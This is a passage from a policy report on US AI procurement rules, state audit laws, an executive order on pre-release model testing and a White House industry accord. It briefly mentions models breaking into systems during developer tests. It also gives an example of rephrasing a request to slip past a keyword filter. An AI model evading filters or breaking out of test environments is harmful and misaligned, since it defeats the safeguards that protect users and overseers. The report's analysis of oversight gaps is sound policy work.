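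M-26-04 doesn't require anyone to test the model. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying weak scrutiny to existing contracts. The criticism is fair, but M-25-22 applies to most of the same purchases, so an agency may have to test the model anyway.

Under OMB's memorandum M-26-04, a model card can affect a purchase in several ways. Agencies must request the card from every bidder, and a footnote lets them use it in scoring if their published criteria include it. OMB also tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The word "material" may also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which can make a company owe the government three times its loss for knowingly making a false statement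 material to payment. That gives vendors a strong reason not to lie in these documents, but less reason to investigate their own products closely.

Neither memorandum requires a vendor to have a frontier safety framework or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A model card may describe the same dangers as a safety framework, but under M-26-04 agencies use it to judge whether the model is truthful and neutral.

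Agencies are still putting M-26-04 into practice. In October 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued model contract language based on it. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles. Officials can adapt the language to each purchase's risk and complexity. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

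### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, so its standard terms apply to a large part of the federal market. It wrote three versions of its clause on language models during 2026, and each later version required less of vendors in some respects.

The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause, in March, would have prohibited AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. It would also have stopped vendors from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). A June draft replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models. It also dropped a licence that would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA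 Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but still objected to the burden of compliance. In particular, it said the rules for passing obligations down to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unworkable. The final version, issued on 28 September, applies these "flow-down" rules only to subcontractors that handle government data. It took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which GSA can make before completing formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, that rulemaking will follow, with public comment.

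The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The clause doesn't require any agency to run the assessments.

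The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. If Larkfield sells a model to an agency and later removes a filter that blocks requests for malicious code, it must report the removal, and the agency can stop using the model. But the clause sets no minimum for the guardrails, so Larkfield would have nothing to report if the model never had such a filter.

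Private certificates are one way for a contractor to show that it has vetted subcontractors that handle government data, as the clause requires. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor can use audit or certification materials, or the subcontractor's own attestation. If a signed statement satisfies the clause as well as an audit does, a subcontractor that wants only to comply will choose the statement.

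A contractor that breaks the clause can lose the contract and may have to pay part of the cost of removing its product, which GSA capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours of learning of them, so the government again depends on vendors to notice and report their own violations.

### Security approval and safety claims

Federal rules require much more outside checking of a product's security than of its safety. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an independent assessor examines the security of a cloud service, and agencies can reuse the result. M-25-22 also requires an agency official to authorise any AI system that runs as a federal information system before the agency deploys it. The GSA clause generally limits government data to agreed premises or to services with FedRAMP authorisation,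 unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing.

| What the agency relies on | Who has to check it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorisation | An independent assessor and government officials | How well the service protects data and systems |
| A test during the purchase | The agency, where practicable | How well the product does the agency's task |
| A model card | Nobody | What the developer says about training, risks and safeguards |
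| The vendor's bias tests | Nobody | How the model did on tests the vendor chose |
| A subcontractor's attestation | Nobody | That the subcontractor says it can protect government data |

A FedRAMP authorisation is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't easily steal a health agency's records from the service, but a buyer can learn little from it about whether the model gives dangerous medical advice or helps a criminal write malware.

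In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its catalogue of approved products. OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking approval under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services. Because that process is lengthy, they had been offering their models to agencies through cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. This was a sensible way to protect data, since the platform stores and carries it. But the platform's security approval would cover a model regardless of how strong the model's own safeguards were.

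GSA also uses FedRAMP for a limited form of deemed compliance. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a contractor with an authorised system can meet the clause's duty to report security incidents by sending the contracting officer its FedRAMP incident reports, if they contain substantially the same information. The contractor must send them to the officer when it files them under FedRAMP. This avoids the gap in SB 53 that could leave California without a copy.

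### Governments that buy models built elsewhere

Most governments buy models from companies based in another country, and few have laws that require those companies to evaluate their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluated models lacked the power to act on what it found.

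The binding duties that did exist fell mostly on the companies and agencies that use or buy AI. A ministry in one of these countries can't assume that the law has already made the developer test its model, so if it wants a test, it has to require one in the contract. Schwab and colleagues don't measure how often ministries do this.

There is a dispute about whether one government's demands can change what a developer sells everywhere. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model in every market and vary only the paperwork, which costs little. A ministry that asks for a thorough risk assessment may then get a better document about an unchanged model. The other side points to the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety measures apply to the model itself, so maintaining a separate version for each market would cost developers more. If both are right, a buyer has more influence when it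 asks for a safeguard in the model than when it asks for a document.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic's limits on the use of its model Claude counted against it as a government vendor. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

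According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. It relied on two statutes, and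 Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it didn't cover a company that enforced contractual limits in good faith. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

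On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from doing national security work that the department considered authorised.

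Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements on notice and response, and that he was retaliating against the company for its views on AI safety. The majority had rejected the retaliation claim. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed panels that sided with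 the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the ban still covers the department's systems and its contractors' work for the department, but it doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying Claude.

Both sides have a serious argument. A military buyer needs to know that a tool will work when it's needed, and a supplier that can train limits into a model could in principle make it refuse a lawful order. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a buyer that dislikes a product's limits can usually buy another. It is harder to say whether the buyer may also forbid its contractors to use the rejected product in their work for the buyer. That may depend on how the courts finally interpret the word "manipulate".

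The case also affects what other vendors will write in their safety documents. M-26-04 requires civilian agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy. One agency may see a firm limit in that policy as a safeguard, while another may see it as a sign that the product is unreliable. A vendor that wants to sell to both might make its policy vaguer, which would tell both agencies less about the product.

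### A certificate worth 10 points

Suppose an agency buys a document-sorting service and awards up to 40 points for price, 50 for quality and 10 for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and any other bid gets 40 times the ratio of the lowest price to its own. Larkfield has the certificate and bids $10 million. Its rival, Brackwell, has no certificate. Both score 40 for quality.

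| Brackwell's bid | Larkfield: price + quality + certificate | Brackwell: price + quality | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 36 + 40 + 10 = 86 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Larkfield |
| $8 million | 32 + 40 + 10 = 82 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Larkfield |
| $7 million | 28 + 40 + 10 = 78 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Brackwell |

In the first two rows, Larkfield wins only because of its certificate. In the third, Brackwell's price is low enough to outweigh the certificate. The bids tie when Brackwell charges $7.5 million, so the certificate lets Larkfield charge up to a third more than an equally good rival.

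That premium depends as much on the weight given to price as on the 10 points for safety. If the agency gave price 70 points and quality 20, and both companies again earned four-fifths of the quality points, Brackwell would win with its $8 million bid by 86 points to 82. Larkfield could charge only about 17% more than Brackwell and still win. An agency can therefore make a 10-point reward for safety worth much less by putting most of the other points on price.

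A higher quality score can also outweigh the certificate. If Brackwell bid $9 million and scored 47 for quality instead of 40, it would win by 87 points to 86. If both companies had a certificate, the 10 points would make no difference, even if one company's safeguards were much better.

If the agency made the certificate a condition of eligibility instead, it would have to reject Brackwell's $7 million bid and pay Larkfield $3 million more. With no other eligible bidder, Larkfield might raise its price further. If the agency made the certificate a contract term, it could accept Brackwell's bid and require Brackwell to obtain a certificate within a year. Brackwell would then run the service uncertified for some of that time, and if Brackwell missed the deadline, the agency would have to decide whether to end a working contract.

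Many US agencies rate bids with words such as "good" or "acceptable" instead of points, and officials then weigh these ratings against price. Officials can therefore give credit for a certificate that involved a more thorough check than another, but bidders find it harder to predict how much a certificate will help them.

### Whether buyers can raise standards

Using purchases in this way could help because buyers can't easily tell how safe an AI product is. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to the market for used cars that the economist George Akerlof described. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one discount every seller's claims, so sellers of good cars can't charge what their cars are worth. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safety can't prove it to customers and may not recover the money. If governments paid more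 for products with a credible certificate, as with the $10 million bid that beat the $8 million one, careful developers would get some of it back.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also explain why asking for documents may not be enough. A developer that lists its model's weaknesses in a model card helps competitors and people who might sue it, while a developer that writes little avoids those risks. An agency that only checks whether each bidder has supplied a card adds to the problem by treating vague and candid cards alike. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to verify how a system performs in use, but this works poorly for rare catastrophes, as does judging verifiers by their results.

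The history of GSA's clause casts some doubt on how much power the government has as a buyer. After contractors objected, GSA dropped or softened several demands, including its ban on foreign components and its detailed rules on neutrality. Some of these changes fixed bad drafting, but others suggest that a government that needs products from a handful of companies must take their objections seriously, even when it is one of their largest customers.

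Governments can use their buying power to promote whatever they value, so purchasing rules can raise safety standards only while the officials in charge want them to. M-26-04 uses this power to promote political neutrality, and the Pentagon used it to oppose limits that Anthropic regarded as essential to safety. A new administration could ask for something else, and vendors would have to rewrite their policies again.

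The costs fall hardest on small suppliers, because a certificate costs much the same whatever the size of the contract. Under the first scoring rule, Larkfield's certificate was worth up to $3 million on a contract for which its rival bid $9 million. If the rival bid $300,000, the certificate would be worth at most $100,000. A small company that had to spend $150,000 to get certified would lose money even if it won the contract, unless it could use the certificate to win others.

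Under the GSA clause, a small company that builds its product on someone else's model is responsible for compliance even though it doesn't control the model. It may depend on the developer to tell it about security incidents or weaker guardrails. A large developer has little reason to negotiate special terms with a small customer, so the company may have to promise the government things it can't guarantee.

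Agencies can reduce these costs and still vet vendors. They could require certificates only for large or risky contracts, let a small bidder obtain one after it wins, or run their own tests instead. Testing would also make box-ticking harder, because a vendor can't pass a test on data it has never seen just by improving its paperwork. But it requires officials who can design the tests and understand the results, and many agencies don't have them.

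## What public bodies check before they rely

Validation is a public body's own check that a private safety standard is adequate and that the developer meets it. It has four levels:

1. Existence: the developer has a safety framework and has published it or handed it over.
2. Compliance: the developer does what the framework promises.
3. Adequacy: the promises would reduce the risk enough if the developer kept them.
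4. Safety: the system itself is safe enough in the way people use it.

Larkfield can pass the existence check by posting a document on its website. An official who reads it doesn't know whether anyone ran the cyberattack test it describes. If she obtains test records showing that staff ran the test and applied the threshold, Larkfield also passes the compliance check. But it fails the adequacy check, because under its framework it withholds a model only if the model can disable a country's power grid without human help.

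Suppose Larkfield now promises to withhold any model that would help an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's computers. The promise is sensible, but the next model could still be dangerous. Testers might miss an ability that a patient criminal finds later, or a customer might connect the model to tools Larkfield never tested it with.

An official can also test a model without reading the framework. She would learn more about that model from a good test than from any document, but little about the next one. Checking whether the company has followed its framework gives her some idea of whether it will keep its promises when it builds the next model. A regulator with enough staff would want to do both.

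### How far each scheme goes

The table gives the highest level that each scheme requires or allows somebody to check.

| Scheme | Highest level | Who checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (bill) | Existence | A court, after harm | Published documents and whatever the lawsuit brings out |
| OMB's M-26-04 | Existence | The agency buying the model | Documents from the vendor |
| California's SB 53 | Compliance | The attorney general, if she investigates | Published documents and summaries sent to the state |
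| Texas's framework defence | Compliance | The attorney general, then a court | Documents the attorney general demands |
| California's AB 1405 | Compliance | A registered auditor, if the company hires one | What the company provides |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance | An auditor the developer must hire | Unredacted documents, under the developer's security rules |
| White House accord | Compliance | An auditor or evaluator the developer hires | Not specified |
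| California's SB 813 | Depends on the audit | A designated verifier, if the developer hires one | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Adequacy | A licensed verifier the developer must hire | Unredacted documents, staff and systems |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequacy, with powers to check safety | The AI Office | Documents, answers to questions and, on demand, the model |
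| OMB's M-25-22 | Safety, for the agency's own task | The agency, or the vendor while the agency watches | The product |
| Executive Order 14409 | Safety, but only cyber capabilities | The National Security Agency with other agencies | The model, if the developer agrees |

These are upper limits, and public bodies often do less. The AI Office, for example, had only asked for information by early December.

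More of these schemes stop at checking compliance than at any other level. One likely reason is that a legislature can order a compliance check without deciding how much risk is acceptable, while an adequacy check requires somebody to decide that.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to pay for an outside audit of their compliance. The law, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The laws in California and New York contain no equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

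The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as SB 53. From January 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and have an annual audit, although the audit requirement starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

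The report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and advice on how to comply better
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them and what authority they have
- the names of the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
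- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it reviewed.

The lead auditor must also sign the report to certify the results.

The auditor's main job is to check whether Larkfield kept its promises. Like SB 53, the Act sets no minimum for a developer's thresholds, so Larkfield could keep its power-grid threshold, apply it faithfully and receive a clean report. The auditor's advice has to cover only how to comply, so the auditor would have no duty to suggest a lower threshold.

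The section the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If Larkfield had announced that its model posed no such risk, the auditor would have to ask what evidence the company had. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents to the state, which is in a different section.

The word "substantially" leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. Suppose Larkfield promised 20 tests and ran all of them except the one for cyberattacks. An auditor who counted tests might call that substantial compliance, but one who considered how much damage a cyberattack could do probably wouldn't.

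### Who may do the Illinois audit

The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. Unlike AB 1405, the Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from reviewing controls it helped design.

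No public body decides in advance who meets these conditions. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline them. They think the law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist yet. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written framework but need to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that expertise, but they mostly test models and don't certify compliance.

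The Malackowskis add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with developers, and that the Act forbids this. That seems to overstate the Act's ban, which covers financial interests and may not cover unpaid research partnerships.

The attorney general could still challenge a developer's poor choice of auditor afterwards, by arguing that an audit by an incompetent auditor is not the audit the Act requires. A court would then have to decide what "demonstrated competence" means. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the Act's $500 million revenue threshold.

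The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect real secrets, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, but they make it harder for another auditor to review the work later.

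Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for access get the report subject to the same redactions. The Act gives them no express right to the full text, though they might obtain it in a lawsuit.

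A clean audit doesn't excuse Larkfield from anything. The Act adds to a developer's duties under other laws, and the hospital keeps its claim. The Act's deemed-compliance clause is broader than California's, because a developer can satisfy the whole Act by following a designated federal document. But that document must require independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

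### The federal government's early look at new models

The federal government has an arrangement under which officials examine the model itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), known as Executive Order 14409, dates from 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for access to new models before their release. The order provides for four steps:

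1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks, with a threshold for the most capable ones.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting other officials. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
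4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from May, would have given the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the NSA found that Larkfield's model could break into hospitals, it could warn the company but couldn't use the order to stop the release. The order also doesn't set minimum safeguards. A very capable model can cross the threshold even if its safeguards are excellent, so the designation doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to release.

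The order doesn't mention CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, so it has no defined role. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and they must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. The May draft left Commerce out of the consultation.

CAISI can therefore advise through NIST, help with testing if the lead departments invite it, and continue to test models under its own agreements with developers. Under the order, it can't set the threshold, designate a model, require a developer to provide one, or delay a release.

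The White House discussed the finished framework with leading AI companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. Nolan reported this two days later in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Her account relies partly on unnamed sources. According to them, the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but nobody has clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies would review each model. They asked for versions as close to release as possible, so they might not find a problem until the company is about to launch.

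The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Small developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. This could happen even though the review doesn't lead to a certificate.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Nothing in the order's text supports that description, but a developer that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to refuse a review. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work where the public can see and question it.

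The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. For many, that sponsor is the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

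A secret test can give the federal government good reason to act, since the NSA knows what it tested. But it gives a state, a court or a buyer little to rely on, because they cannot see the threshold or the result and could learn only that a developer took part.

### The White House accord

Four months after the order, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing a break-in by one of its models during tests. The accord fits on a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls:

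1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
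4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Under the accord's wording, the outside auditor checks whether a control works as intended, which auditors normally distinguish from whether it is well designed. Suppose Larkfield has a filter that blocks every request containing the word "ransomware". A criminal can get past it by asking for "a program that locks files until the owner pays". An auditor who kept to the accord's wording could still approve the filter, because it does what its designers intended.

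Under the accord, the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to avoid agreeing on anything strict enough to delay a competitor's model, which would leave each auditor with only the audited company's own standards to work with.

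The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It contains only a suggestion that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Other laws could still apply to what a company claims about its audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A signatory that falsely claimed to have been audited could face a similar inquiry, while one that admitted it had no auditor would probably face only embarrassment.

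On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the commitments, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" for the independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

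The dates make the accord more useful, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies can hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on the scope of its work before it knows what standards the controls must meet. The White House gave no date for a first audit report, and the board committee could meet before the auditor has found anything.

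The announcement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. It refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. If the companies read it that way, the audits could go beyond compliance, though nothing in the accord would require that.

### What a serious audit would need

The arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor, what standard it applies and who sees the result.

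| Scheme | Who chooses | Standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer's own controls | The developer's board |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government officials do the testing | A classified threshold | Officials, and developers where appropriate |
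| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | An acceptable reduction in catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary in full, the public with redactions |

If Larkfield signed the accord, it could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to chemical threats and show the report only to its board. It could then truthfully announce that an outside firm had assessed its safeguards. The hospital could not know that the firm never looked at cyberattacks.

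Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, describes similar problems in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and accept an independent review of their work. She says they also need enough evidence, and enough independence to report a serious weakness when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. She is right that the accord leaves these matters undefined, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

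Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with how much an auditor has to take on trust. Of their four levels of assurance, the lowest covers a system over a limited period and the highest involves continuous checks. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want auditors to examine not only released products but also a company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

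An Illinois audit would probably rank near the bottom of this scale. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the Act gives it no express right to test a model or interview staff. The auditor could easily discover that Larkfield had forgotten to run a test, but would find it much harder to discover that Larkfield had run it and falsified the result, because the evidence would come from Larkfield.

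These levels of assurance are separate from the levels of validation. An auditor with complete access might check only whether Larkfield applied its power-grid threshold, and could be almost certain that it did even if the threshold was too high. Another auditor might decide that the threshold was too high after reading only the published framework.

### Accrediting the auditors

The Malackowskis want an organised profession with independence standards, peer review, accreditation and a way to hold auditors accountable when their judgement is wrong. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, and accreditation "where appropriate". In accreditation, a separate body examines an auditor's competence and impartiality before clients rely on the auditor, and can later withdraw its approval. California's register involves no such examination, and the FRONTIER Act would license only the verifiers of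 the largest developers.

An accreditation body would need a standard to test auditors against. ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standard provide this for management systems, but no comparable standard covers how to judge whether a frontier model's safeguards are strong enough. An auditor accredited to review management systems may know very little about judging safeguards, but a developer could still present the accreditation as proof that the auditor is competent to do so.

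Strict accreditation could also exclude the organisations that know most about dangerous capabilities. These are often small research groups that have never done a formal audit, while large accounting firms would find the paperwork easy. Desai argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. An accreditation body could approve teams that include both, or approve an auditor for one kind of work, such as testing for cyber capabilities or reviewing internal controls.

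Illinois could do some of this without new legislation. The attorney general could publish guidance on what the office would accept as demonstrated competence. The guidance wouldn't bind a court, but developers would have good reason to follow it, and auditors would know what to prepare for.

### Whether a partial check is better than none

Supporters of these schemes can reply that every profession takes time to develop. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator started in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. In their account, someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, a profession then forms around the measurement, and the market comes to trust it. They regard the lack of qualified auditors in Illinois as a normal stage, not a flaw in the law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand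 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* similarly treats the roughly year and a half before 2028 as time to build expertise.

Illinois has good reasons to start with compliance audits. Even a compliance audit gives Larkfield a reason to keep its promises, because an outsider will ask for the test records and sign a report about them. Auditors will also learn which records are missing and which promises are too vague to check. If Illinois waited until somebody could audit at the highest level of assurance, it might wait many years, and nobody would have a reason to train auditors in the meantime.

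The comparison with Underwriters Laboratories is imperfect, though. Insurers lost money when buildings burned, so they had reason to want accurate tests. An AI auditor's client is the developer, which may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one.

A partial check can also make things worse if people drop a better check because of it. Suppose a group of hospitals tests AI products before buying them and catches 60% of serious faults. An audit would catch 30%. If the two checks are independent, the results for every 100 serious faults are:

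- the hospitals' own tests alone: 40 faults get through
- both checks: 28 get through (40 × 0.7)
- the audit alone: 70 get through.

The audit helps as long as the hospitals keep testing. If they stop because they trust it, they will miss 30 more faults than they did before the audit existed.

Illinois adds an audit to a developer's other duties and leaves the hospital's right to sue unchanged, so a weak audit mostly costs the developer money. A state that gave developers an affirmative defence in return for the same audit would be removing another protection, so it would first need to know much more about the audit's quality. While the auditing profession is still forming, legislatures can reasonably require audits, but they have little basis for letting an audit excuse a developer from anything.

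Early audit practice may also be hard to change. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but hardly any exist for frontier models. The accord's auditors are due to be in place a year before the Illinois duty begins, and several of the same companies will probably be subject to both. If those first audits are narrow, developers may argue in 2028 that narrow audits have become the generally accepted standard.

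## How much a developer's framework or a safety rating shows

Until outside audits of frontier developers become routine, officials who rely on private assessments will mostly have a developer's risk level for its own model, an outsider's grade for the company, or a certificate for how the company manages AI. Each covers something different, and any of them may be out of date by the time an official reads it.

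### Levels that developers give their own models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by what they can do. A model is "High" in a field such as cybersecurity if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels mainly describe precautions. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company moves it to a higher level of protection. A buyer who compares OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "level 3" is therefore comparing a dangerous capability with a set of safeguards.

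In both cases the company interprets the tests and assigns the level. A high level may reflect careful testing, since a developer that barely looks for dangerous abilities will rarely find any. A law that exempted every model below "High" from some duty would therefore give developers a reason to test less.

A developer can also change what a level means. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, describe how Google revised its cybersecurity threshold two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The old threshold was whether a model would cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The new one is whether its help would add to expected harm "at severe scale". Google also introduced a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro reportedly solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old test, up from six for earlier models, but none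 of the 13 in the new one.

Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that the model may have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. That is possible, though solving practice challenges doesn't prove that a model makes real attacks ten times cheaper. Google had a good reason for a new test, because a test on which one model gets a nearly perfect score can't measure its successor. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new test is better or just more convenient. A public body could require results from both tests whenever a developer replaces one, so that everyone can see how much the change matters.

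### What the graders found

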